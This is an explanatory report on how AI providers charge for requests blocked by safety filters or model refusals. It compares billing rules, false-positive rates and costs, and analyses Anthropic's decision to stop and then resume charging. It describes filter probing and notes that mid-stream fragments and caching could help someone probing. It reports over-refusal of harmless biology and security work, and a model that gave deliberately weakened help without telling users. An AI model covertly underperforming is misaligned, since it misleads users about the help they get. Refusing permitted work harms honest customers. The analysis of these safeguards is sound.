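# Charging for blocked AI requests: effects on filter probing and on providers' incentives

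## What happens when an AI service blocks a request, and what does the block cost?

Companies that sell access to AI models don't answer every request. A request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, for example, may trigger an automatic check, or the model itself may decline. A request is blocked if it returns no usable answer for either reason, and the provider has to decide whether to charge for it.

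Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges for blocked requests in some subject areas and not in others, according to its developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*. The company says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. These attempts usually involve probing, which means sending many varied requests to find out what a filter lets through. Charging for blocks makes probing more expensive, but customers also pay when the filter blocks harmless requests by mistake, and the provider earns some income from its own filter.

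Most of these charges arise on an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives the answers. Providers bill API traffic by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Input tokens are the prompt and any documents or earlier conversation sent with it. Output tokens cost more because a model can process a prompt largely in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon, the same ratio of one to five.

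### How a filter decides

A safety classifier is a separate automated check that scores a request or an answer for risk and can stop it. It is often a language model itself, smaller than the one it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adapted Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. The provider blocks a request when its risk score is above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold blocks more requests.

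An invented example shows the effects of that choice. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones in a day, and the classifier scores each from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.8, it blocks 8 of the dangerous requests and 20 of the harmless ones. Those 20 are false positives, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked, is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. To catch more of the dangerous requests, the provider lowers the threshold to 0.6. The classifier now blocks 9 of the 10, but it also blocks 100 harmless requests, which raises the false-positive rate to 1%.

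Of the 109 requests blocked at the lower threshold, 100 were harmless. When harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is very small.

Developers often decide what refusal rate they will tolerate and set the filter's threshold to match. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it withstood attack. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues' figure counts all flagged traffic, including harmful requests, but the two rates are nearly equal if almost all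 traffic is harmless. Both figures are for a filter that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for another subject could refuse many more harmless requests.

### Where a request can stop

The table below values the provider's work on a 412-token prompt, the size of the sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation, at list prices, regardless of who pays. The text rows use Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and the last row uses the price of Google's video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

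| Where the request stops | Computing done by then | What the customer has | Work at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input | The check, and at most one pass over the prompt | A refusal notice | Up to $0.003 |
| The model's own refusal (60 tokens) | The prompt and a short answer | A few sentences declining | $0.006 |
| Check during streaming (after 600 tokens) | The prompt and part of the answer | A fragment | $0.027 |
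| Check on a finished 15-second video | The whole job | A refusal notice | $1.04 |

A block at the input check comes before the customer has received any of the answer. How much the provider has spent by then depends on whether the model starts before the check finishes. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* covers filters that Amazon's cloud customers configure themselves. If one of these filters blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers who add their own checks, describes two options. Developers can run the check first, so that a block uses no model tokens, or run it alongside the model. The second option is the default and saves waiting time, but the model may already have used tokens by the time the check blocks the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to check first when starting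 the main model is too costly or risky, and to run both together when speed matters more.

The check itself now adds little to computing costs. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7%, and its newer system adds about 1%. Most of the saving comes from running a very cheap screen on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design for language models, reports that Google DeepMind's first screen passes about 8% of traffic to a stronger model, and that the two together cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running the stronger model on everything.

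Anthropic's cheap screen is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it processes text, so it can't run until the main model has started on the prompt. The provider may therefore have paid to process the entire input even if the customer receives nothing. That cost hardly matters for 412 tokens, but Gemini 4 Neon accepts up to a million tokens at once. At Google's price of $3 per million input tokens, a full prompt costs more to process than the video in the table costs to make.

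If the prompt passes the check, the model may still decline. To do so, it processes the prompt and generates a few sentences saying that it cannot help, so the provider does the same work as for any other short answer. Many current models also generate hidden "thinking" tokens before they reply, and Google bills these at the output price. If a model generates 500 thinking tokens before a 40-token refusal, the output costs about one cent on Gemini 4 Carbon, over ten times what the visible words would cost alone.

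Most text services can stream an answer, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that scores the prompt first and then the answer as it streams, in batches of tokens, each in the context of the prompt. They chose this design partly because some attacks become detectable only once the model has begun to respond. A block at this point, called a mid-stream refusal, leaves the customer with part of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it. The fragment is of little use to an honest customer, but it might help someone probing the filter, since it shows how far an answer can get before the filter blocks it.

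Some providers check an answer before showing it. OpenAI does this for some users it suspects of breaking its rules: it delays the stream while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the user sees no tokens. When AWS's filters block an answer, they replace it with a preset message, and the customer pays for the model's work and for the checks on both the prompt and the answer. These blocks can look the same to the customer as a block on the prompt, even though the provider may have generated a complete answer.

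### Why a blocked video costs so much more

Providers have less opportunity to stop video generation early. A typical video model starts with random noise across the whole clip and cleans it up over dozens of passes, rather than making the clip one second at a time, so there is little to inspect until late in the process. The provider can check the prompt at the start with little compute, but if the problem shows only in the video itself, the provider finds out after doing nearly all the work.

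Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, calculated where that work goes and then measured it on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Their main test model, WAN2.1, turns every prompt into 512 text tokens and processes them once. The number of tokens that represent the clip is

ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

where T is the number of frames, and H and W are the height and width in pixels. At the model's default settings (81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels) this comes to 76,500 tokens, and the model goes through all of them at each of 50 steps. Within a step it relates every token to every other, so the work grows roughly with the square of ℓ. Doubling the number of frames nearly quadruples it. The prompt's share of the total is negligible.

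Delavande and colleagues compared seven open video models. Generating one clip used between 0.14 and 415 watt-hours, and took from less than a second to 31 minutes for about five seconds of video.

Commercial prices show a similar gap. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced Google's new video model, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds, and a 30% price cut. After the cut, 720p video costs about $0.07 a second, or $1.04 for a full-length clip, according to a software directory's summary of Google's price list (TrustList, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Input to the same model costs $1.50 per million tokens, so a 412-token prompt costs about $0.0006, and the finished clip costs about 1,700 times as much. Prices are only a rough guide to Google's own costs, but margins would have to be very unusual to explain a gap that large. Still images fall in between, at roughly 3 to 24 cents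 each on Google Cloud's price list.

Customers have noticed the difference between an early block and a late one. In *Image Generation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes two checks on image requests. A block at the first check appeared to cost nothing, while a block after generation had started cost 37 cents. The user admits to only light testing, and a reply calls the description of the checks speculation. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a thread on a Google forum, a developer who found no explicit answer in the documentation asks whether the company bills for a video that it blocks after generation has begun.

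### Four ways to pay for a block

A blocked request can cost the customer money, count against their rate limit or quota, waste their time, and put their account at risk. When a block costs money, the provider bills for some or all of the tokens in the request, under rules that vary by company.

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per minute or per day, and is also called a quota when it is a fixed allowance. Anthropic counts a refused request against the customer's rate limit whether or not it bills for the request. An unbilled block can therefore still use up capacity that the customer needed for other work.

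Blocks can delay answers, most clearly with fallback, which sends a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model that may answer it. When Anthropic's servers switch models before any output, the customer waits through the declined attempt and then for the second one to start. OpenAI's delayed streams also make customers wait, and the company suggests that developers show a loading spinner in the meantime.

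Repeated blocks increase the risk to an account. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones receives errors and a warning email. If it keeps sending them, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. For a company whose product depends on GPT-5, losing access could matter far more than the price of the refused prompts.

Of the four, only money passes from the customer to the provider, so a charge for blocked requests could change what either side does. The first question is whether the customer or the provider changes behaviour. The second is whether customers probe the filter less or merely send fewer requests, and whether the provider filters more or less.

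## What do providers charge for blocked requests?

Some providers charge nothing for a blocked request, and others charge the ordinary price of the work they did. Anthropic sets the charge by subject area. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, charges a fixed violation fee, regardless of the computing used.

Google doesn't charge for a blocked request if the block is returned as an error. Under Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, customers pay only for requests that return status code 200, which means success. Google's *Billing*, a guide for developers who use the Gemini API directly, exempts requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, though they still count against the customer's quota. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, doesn't charge for requests it refuses, according to its *Content Policy*. Black Forest Labs' *Do I Get Charged for Failed API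 Calls?* exempts calls to its image service that end in an "error" status but doesn't mention safety blocks.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its Foundry platform, charges for any request its service has processed, even if a content filter then returns an error. AWS also charges for blocked requests, and the amount depends on whether its filter blocks the prompt or the answer.

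According to its *Pricing*, SpaceXSI charges customers $0.05 for each violation it catches before generation in its Responses API, one of the interfaces that software uses to access Grok. In other cases, the customer still pays for the generation.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, *Cybersecurity checks* and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explain when the company stops a request, but none of them gives a billing rule.

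The table shows the published rules as of early December 2026 for providers other than Anthropic. The last column includes a date if the provider's page has one, and "not stated" means the page has no rule for that case.

| Service | Block before output | Block after output starts | Counts against limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Responses API | $0.05 fee | Ordinary price | Not stated | SpaceXSI, October 10, 2026 |
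| Gemini on Google's cloud platform | Free if it returns an error code | Ordinary price if the code is already 200 | Not stated | Google Cloud |
| Gemini API | Free if it returns a 400 or 500 error | Not stated for streamed answers | Yes | Google |
| Models on Microsoft Foundry | Ordinary price if any processing took place | Ordinary price | Not stated | Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Price of the check | Price of both checks and the model | Not stated | AWS |
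| OpenAI, text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, images | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | *Image Generation* |
| Speechify, speech | Free | Doesn't occur | No characters deducted | Speechify |
| Black Forest Labs, images | Free for an "error" status; safety blocks not stated | Same | Not stated | Black Forest Labs, June 12, 2026 |

### Why an error can be free when a written refusal isn't

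When software sends a request over the web, the server replies with a three-digit status code and any content. Codes in the 200s mean the request succeeded, codes in the 400s usually mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. If a safety classifier blocks a prompt, the server can return a 400 error with no answer.

A model refusal is an ordinary written reply, so the server returns status code 200 and counts the tokens. A billing system that relies on status codes can't distinguish such a refusal from a useful answer.

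Developers can see the same difference in OpenAI's API, as a user explains in *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, a forum thread about o1, an early reasoning model. A block returns a 400 error, while a refusal returns a normal response with a refusal message in place of the usual content. The user also points out that customers were paying for the reasoning o1 used to check their requests against OpenAI's policies.

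A provider can therefore change what customers pay for blocked requests without changing its price list. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer describes two Gemini models that handled unsafe prompts differently. Gemini 3 Pro blocked them, gave "SAFETY" as the reason and used no tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by this account, received the prompt with a hidden safety instruction added and wrote a refusal, and Google billed for the prompt, the instruction, the model's thinking and the refusal.

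A single blocked request costs little. At Google Cloud's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens), a 500-token prompt, 500 tokens of thinking and a 40-token refusal would cost about three-quarters of a cent, plus the cost of the hidden instruction.

This is one developer's report, and the post includes no logs or invoices. The developer says nothing in the response reveals the hidden instruction, so the claim about the instruction is hard to check. The claim about billing is more plausible, because a written refusal normally returns code 200 and Google charges for requests that return that code.

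The free block on Gemini 3 Pro is harder to explain from the published rule, which is about status codes. The "SAFETY" label is a field inside the response rather than a status code, so the rule doesn't determine whether the customer pays.

The developer asked Google to go back to blocking such prompts outright, or to label the refusals and waive the charge. Failing that, Google could show the added instruction so that customers could check their bills. Without a label, customers who want to know how much they spend on refusals have to search the text of the answers.

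Streaming complicates a rule based on status codes, because the server sends its code before the first words of the answer. If a refusal comes mid-stream, the server has already signalled success. Under a literal reading of Google Cloud's rule, the customer would pay for that request, although Google doesn't discuss the case. Similarly, OpenAI warns that customers with "zero data retention", whose traffic it doesn't store, may receive an error mid-stream if its cybersecurity check flags a streamed request.

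Speechify avoids the problem by finishing its check before it sends any audio. A 200 response means the text has passed, and a refusal is always a 400 error rather than a recording that breaks off. This is easier for a speech service than for a chatbot, because the recording contains only the words the customer submitted, whereas a chatbot's answer can be dangerous in ways its provider can't see in the prompt.

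### Charging for the work done

Microsoft charges for a request if the service did any processing, regardless of the status code. Its examples of charged requests include a 400 error from a content filter and a 408 error from a timeout. Customers don't pay for a 401 error, which means their credentials failed, or a 429 error, which means they exceeded their rate limit.

The same 400 error can therefore be free at Google but cost money at Microsoft. The difference is negligible on a short prompt, but if a customer attaches a 100,000-token document and the model costs $2 per million input tokens, each blocked attempt could cost 20 cents at Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculates the charge for a partly processed request, or whether customers pay for a complete answer that the filter withheld.

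When Google Cloud filtered a response from PaLM 2, the family of models that came before Gemini, it charged only for the input and absorbed the cost of generating the response. Google's price example uses a 200-character prompt and a 400-character answer. At the listed rates, the prompt cost $0.00005 and the answer $0.0002, so a customer whose answer was filtered paid a fifth of the normal price. This rule now appears only on a pricing page for legacy models.

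AWS charges for filtering separately from the model. Customers who use Bedrock Guardrails pay only for the policies they switch on, such as content filters, banned topics or the detection of personal information, and they pay for these checks whether or not the request is blocked. A blocked prompt costs less than a successful request because the customer pays only to check the prompt, not for the model or a check on its response.

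The check itself costs very little. A setup guide from Tech Jacks Solutions lists AWS's content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, or $0.00015 per unit, after an 80% price cut in December 2024. The per-unit price is less than 1/300 of SpaceXSI's violation fee.

Microsoft also sells a standalone filter, Content Safety. Microsoft charges by the number of images or text records the customer submits, whether or not the filter blocks them. A text record can hold up to 1,000 characters.

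### What OpenAI's customers report

OpenAI's lack of a billing rule for stopped requests matters because the company encourages some users to try again. When it stops an allowed biology or cybersecurity request, OpenAI suggests resubmitting it with a narrower scope, for example without exploit details that a defensive task doesn't need, but says that new wording doesn't guarantee an answer. If OpenAI charges for stopped requests, a customer who follows this advice may pay several times and still get no answer.

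Customers' reports suggest that OpenAI does charge for at least some failed requests. In *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, an older forum thread, a user reports being billed over $100 for them. Another user suggests that the model refused the requests after generating hidden reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills at the output price. That would make them model refusals, but the explanation comes only from that other user.

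*The Batch API Decided to Make Hundreds of Requests* (May 2026), a customer's post about OpenAI's batch service, quotes an email from the company's support team. The service takes many requests at once and returns the results later. According to the email, OpenAI bills for completed tasks even if the customer mainly received error messages, but doesn't charge for a batch that expired before any work was done. This resembles Microsoft's rule, but the quoted passage doesn't mention safety checks, and OpenAI may not count a request stopped by a check as completed work.

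OpenAI does not tell developers what a blocked image request costs. Its developer guide *Image Generation* describes a "moderation_blocked" error, which may come with a note on whether the block arose from the prompt and uploaded pictures or from the generated image. The note can also give a broad category, such as harassment or violence, but not the classifier's scores.

The bill could depend heavily on whether a request is blocked before or after the image is generated. Text input for OpenAI's newest image models costs $5 per million tokens, so a 100-token prompt costs $0.0005. A square, high-quality image from the older GPT Image 2 costs $0.211, over 400 times as much. The guide has no billing rule for either kind of block, and the best available evidence is still the forum user's lightly tested report that OpenAI charges only for late blocks. Customers who generate images within a conversation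 also pay for the text model's tokens, so a blocked image might cost them something even if OpenAI doesn't charge for the image itself.

### Blocked videos

While OpenAI's video service, Sora, was running, customers reported charges for videos they never received. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026 and scheduled the end of the Sora API for September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

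Several of them did so in October 2025 in the thread *Sora 2 API charges money on failed run at 100% progress*. One lost about $4 on an eight-second clip that failed at 87%. Another asked for a refund of $0.80, and OpenAI's support team replied that credits are used up whether or not a request succeeds, because the system allocates resources either way. An OpenAI employee later agreed that the failed run shouldn't have cost anything, and restored some credits. The job records in the thread show a failed status with no error message, so these may well have been technical faults rather than safety blocks. But the policy, as support described it, applied to both.

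In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a thread about safety blocks, a user who had bought $50 of Sora credits reported losing several of them to moderation notices that came back almost immediately. By this account, OpenAI charged the full price of a video whether the filter stopped the prompt at the start or the clip near the end. Another participant offered to pass the case to OpenAI's staff, but the thread contains no official reply. If the user's report is accurate, customers sometimes paid for a complete video when OpenAI had done little more than check a prompt.

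Google seems to waive the charge for at least some blocked videos made with its Veo models. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, customers get an error message if the filter blocks the prompt, and fewer videos than they requested if it blocks a generated video. If a customer asks for four videos and gets three, Google Cloud's rule about status codes doesn't settle whether they pay for three or four, because the request has partly succeeded. The developer who raised the billing question in *Veo 3.1 Fast* also asked about a clip from which the filter has removed some frames or segments, and the thread has no answer to that either.

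*Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives* is a more detailed report from a developer who was making an animated scene set in the 1940s. The developer tried to generate the same clip three times, with less in the prompt each time, and every attempt failed. The last prompt asked only for the main character reacting to an empty street. Google attributed the failure to the audio, listed safety filters as one possible cause, and told the developer that the attempt was free. The operation had finished without an error, so Google can treat a block as free even when it doesn't return an error code. The three failures still used 30% of the developer's quota of 10 video requests a day. This follows the rule in Google's billing guide that the customer pays nothing but the request counts against the quota.

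Google's newer video model may have different terms. A user complains in *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable* that Google took credits for videos it refused to make. The complaint may be about a subscription product rather than the API, in which case it wouldn't contradict the Veo report.

### Flat fee or token price

SpaceXSI's violation fee is the only published charge in the table that can exceed the price of a successful request. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, so a 500-token prompt costs $0.001, and the fee is 50 times that. The two are equal when

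n × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.05

which gives n = 25,000 tokens. The next table extends the comparison to longer prompts. Its last row uses a higher rate, $4 per million, because SpaceXSI doubles its prices for the whole request once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens.

| Blocked prompt | Price of the input tokens | Compared with the $0.05 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | $0.001 | The fee is 50 times as much |
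| 5,000 tokens | $0.01 | The fee is 5 times as much |
| 25,000 tokens | $0.05 | Equal |
| 150,000 tokens | $0.30 | The tokens cost 6 times as much |
| 250,000 tokens | $1.00 | The tokens cost 20 times as much |

A flat fee is the same for prompts of any length, so it is highest relative to the token price for short probes. A thousand blocked prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $50 in fees, compared with $1 at the token price.

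At a token price, blocked requests cost more in long conversations with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the agent's software typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including any files and results it has collected. If a filter blocks a 150,000-token request, the customer pays 30 cents at the token price and 5 cents under the flat fee. The token price applies to all 150,000 tokens even if a single suspicious line in a file triggered the block.

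Caching reduces this difference. Providers usually discount text that they have recently processed, and SpaceXSI charges $0.50 per million cached tokens for Grok 4.7 instead of $2. A fully cached prompt would have to reach 100,000 tokens to cost as much as the fee.

The fee also makes an early block more expensive for the customer than a late one on many short requests, even though the late block costs SpaceXSI more. Suppose SpaceXSI stops a 500-token request after Grok has written 600 tokens of the answer. At $6 per million output tokens, the customer pays $0.0046 in total, less than a tenth of the fee for a block before generation. The answer would have to reach about 8,200 tokens before the customer paid as much for the late block as for the early one.

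SpaceXSI's general wording suggests that customers still pay for a video if the company finds a violation after generating it. The company charges up to $0.25 per second for 1080p video, so a blocked 10-second clip could cost $2.50, which is 50 times the fee.

SpaceXSI doesn't specify whether customers pay for their input tokens on top of the fee. It also offers an interface called Chat Completions, but gives no separate rule for violations it catches there before generation. SpaceXSI uses its own system to determine what counts as a violation, and its pricing page doesn't mention refunds for requests flagged by mistake.

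## Why did Anthropic stop charging for refusals and then start again?

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests refused before any output. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, whose filters it expected to block some harmless work. On September 24 it began charging for these refusals again in three subject areas. Anthropic says that it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and that its filters produce few false positives in those areas.

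### How refusals became free

In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that it would bill for output tokens up to the point of refusal. It didn't mention input tokens, but customers were presumably paying for those too, because in June Anthropic waived the charge for refusals with no output, and that charge could only have been for input.

That rule and the 2026 changes apply only to blocks by safety classifiers. Refusals that the model writes itself still arrive as standard text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

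According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on May 28, 2026, the company documented a field that gives the subject area of each refusal, which at first was cybersecurity, biology or blank. On June 2, it stopped billing on the Claude API for refusals with no output. Anthropic gave no reason in the June 2 entry.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) give a reason in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide published a week later, on the day Fable 5 launched. They explain that Anthropic changed its billing to minimise what fallback costs customers. They describe Fable 5's safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and say that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. This understated the problem in biology, where Anthropic had blocked almost all queries at launch and expected many false positives, as it later acknowledged in *Improving Fable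 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Under the old rule, a customer with an ordinary biology question would have paid for Fable 5's refusal and then for a second model's answer.

In June, Anthropic also stopped counting refusals toward rate limits if they came before any output. Under the published rules, someone probing the filter could therefore send any number of prompts that it blocked before any output, without paying for them or using up their allowance, though they still risked losing their account.

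When Fable 5 launched, it didn't visibly refuse requests in one of the areas where Anthropic now charges for refusals. It gave deliberately weakened help with some work on building advanced AI models without telling the user, so there were no refusals to charge for or make free. After critics objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its announcement that flagged requests would now switch openly to Claude Opus 4.8, with a reason given on the API.

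### What Anthropic charges for now

Since September 24, Anthropic has billed for a refusal before output if its classifier assigns the request to one of three categories:

- **Biology:** requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- **Frontier AI development:** requests that could help someone build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
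- **Reasoning extraction:** requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Competitors can use such text for distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Refusals before any output remain free for cybersecurity, for "general harms" (other areas of the usage policy) and for requests with no named category. For mid-stream refusals in every category, the customer pays for the input and the part of the answer that has already arrived, as was the case throughout the summer.

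The September rule applies on every platform, including the cloud services that resell Claude. Anthropic has also reversed the June exemption from rate limits, but the September 24 release note covers only billing, so it doesn't show when this changed.

### Few mistakes, or a low rate of mistakes?

Anthropic gives two reasons for charging for refusals. The first, disrupting attempts to get around its filters, applies to refusals in general. The second, that false positives are rare, explains why the company charges in some categories and not in others.

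Cybersecurity shows how much the second reason matters. Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for users of Fable 5 and 5.1, that even routine security work will often trigger a fallback. A charge for cybersecurity refusals would therefore fall on many honest customers. Anthropic has left early refusals free, although attackers have plenty of motive to probe the cybersecurity filter and a charge might disrupt them as much as anyone.

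Anthropic describes its second reason in two ways. Its developer documentation refers to low *volumes* of false positives, while the help page says false-positive *rates* are lowest in these categories. Neither page gives figures. The number of false positives can be low simply because few people ask about a subject, so a low volume doesn't imply a low rate.

Anthropic estimated in June that its restriction on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million. Suppose that half of those 300 are harmless, and that the million requests include 1,000 harmless ones about training systems or AI chips. Suppose also that the million include 100,000 harmless requests about security, and that the cybersecurity filter blocks 1% of them.

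| Invented example, per million requests | Frontier AI development | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests on the subject | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| False positives | 150 | 1,000 |
| Share of harmless requests on the subject | 15% | 1% |
| Share of all requests | 0.015% | 0.1% |

The AI-development filter makes far fewer mistakes in total, but a harmless question about AI chips is 15 times as likely to be blocked as one about security. The last row suggests that Anthropic's two descriptions could both be true if the company divides false positives by all its traffic, since the category with the lowest volume would then also have the lowest rate.

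The share of blocked requests that were harmless matters more to a customer charged for a refusal. In the example, that share is half for AI development. Anthropic could meet its own low-volume test while half the charges in a category fell on honest customers.

In its August post on biology, Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content that the classifier isn't meant to cover. The classifier is meant to block "dual-use" research, which could serve either a medical or a harmful purpose. If it blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question about virology, the block isn't a false positive under this definition, and the researcher pays for the request under the September rule. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the same definition when it chose the billed categories.

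The August post does support the claim that mistakes in biology had become rarer. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what its biology classifier should block, and then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. This was seven weeks before billing resumed, and it makes the timing easier to understand, because a charge in June would have fallen on nearly everyone who asked Fable 5 about biology. But the 85% drop doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes.

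### What a refused conversation costs

A refusal often leads to a second charge, for the model that answers instead. Claude's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. API customers have to set up fallback themselves, and can name the second model or let Anthropic choose it. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends most flagged cybersecurity requests in its apps to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Both models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

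Switching models in a long conversation is expensive because each model has its own cache, so a conversation stored for Fable has to be stored again for Opus. According to Anthropic's pricing page, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it back on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 costs a tenth of the normal price.

Fallback credit removes this extra cost. A refusal can carry a token, a kind of voucher that the customer's software sends back with the retry. Anthropic then bills the retry as if the conversation had been on the second model all along. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* requires the software to redeem the voucher within five minutes, from the same organisation and workspace, and with an essentially unchanged prompt. Anthropic's own fallback tools do this automatically. Refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and refusals in batches carry no credit.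 The credit covers only the cost of moving the conversation between caches, so a customer who pays for a biology refusal doesn't get that money back.

When Fable 5.2 refuses a 100,000-token conversation before output, at $8 per million input tokens, the refusal costs $0.80 if the classifier flags it for biology and nothing if it flags it for cybersecurity. The table adds the cost of a 1,000-token answer from an Opus model, assuming that the same text has the same number of tokens in both models.

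| Reason for the block | Is the conversation cached? | Fable 5.2 refusal | Opus input | Opus answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No | $0.80 | $0.50 | $0.025 | $1.325 |
| Cybersecurity | No | $0 | $0.50 | $0.025 | $0.525 |
| Biology | Yes, with fallback credit | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.025 | $0.095 |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, with fallback credit | $0 | $0.05 | $0.025 | $0.075 |

The cached rows assume the whole conversation was already in Fable's cache. Anthropic bills these refusals "like any other request", so the cached text should cost $0.20 per million tokens, Fable 5.2's cache-read price. Without fallback credit, storing the conversation for Opus would cost $0.625 instead of the $0.05 shown.

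Caching therefore affects the bill more than the subject of the request does. It cuts the price of the biology refusal from 80 cents to 2 cents. Honest customers in long conversations benefit, but so does someone probing the filter who caches a long opening and changes only the last few lines.

Even in the categories where refusals are free, the customer pays if the refusal comes mid-stream. If the cybersecurity classifier stops Fable 5.2 after 600 tokens of output in an uncached conversation, the customer pays $0.80 for the input and $0.024 for the partial response. The customer cannot control whether the block comes before or after the response begins.

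Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests blocked as reasoning extraction. It advises developers to rewrite the prompt, because the trigger is often an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad. Until a developer finds that instruction, each uncached attempt at this length costs 80 cents and produces no answer.

Charges for repeated refusals in one conversation can add up in the other categories too, because the text that triggered the refusal stays in the history. To limit this, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, and sends later requests straight to that model if those requests also have server-side fallback switched on. A customer without fallback could pay for the same refusal at every turn.

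### What the change could reveal

Anthropic started charging for refusals in some categories on a known date and left others free. The change may therefore serve as a natural experiment, with groups similar to the treatment and comparison groups of a trial. If the charge discourages probing, probing should fall more after September 24 in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction than in cybersecurity and general harms.

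Let B₁ and B₂ be the number of probing attempts in the billed categories before and after the change, and U₁ and U₂ the same for the unbilled ones. The estimated effect is

(B₂ / B₁) ÷ (U₂ / U₁) − 1

Suppose attempts in the billed categories fall from 1,000 to 700 a week while attempts in the unbilled ones fall from 5,000 to 4,500. The estimated effect of billing is 0.7 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about −22%. Dividing by 0.9 removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in traffic. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same proportion.

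Counting the accounts that send many close variations of a prompt after a refusal would be more informative than counting refusals, because most refusals may come from people who aren't probing. If those accounts became less active while customers with an occasional refusal carried on as before, the charge would be working as Anthropic intends. The opposite pattern would suggest that the charge mainly drives away honest customers.

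Unfortunately for anyone trying to measure the effect, Anthropic changed a great deal else at around the same time.

| Date in 2026 | What else changed | What it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned after a suspension, with new cybersecurity safeguards | The unbilled comparison group |
| August 6 | Anthropic updated the biology classifier, first on its own services | Biology refusals |
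| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launched, with limits on editing the text around its reasoning for new API accounts | All categories, especially reasoning extraction |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 launched | All categories, as customers switched models |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 launched | All categories, as customers switched models |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 launched at a 20% lower price, with the editing limits extended to all accounts | All categories, and the size of the charge |

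The retuned classifiers are the most serious problem, because a more lenient filter produces fewer refusals even if everyone sends the same prompts. Anthropic described new cybersecurity safeguards when it restored Fable 5 in July, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had adjusted its safety interventions again for Fable 5.1. Anthropic could correct for this by running one fixed classifier over prompts from before and after September 24. It would need to have kept the prompts, and its standard retention period for Fable models is 30 days.

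New models complicate a study of the billing change because Anthropic sets the safeguards separately for each one. A study could follow only the customers who stayed on Fable 5.1 from September 1 to November 9. That would leave about three weeks before the billing change and six after it, and customers who did not switch when Opus 5.5 arrived may not be typical.

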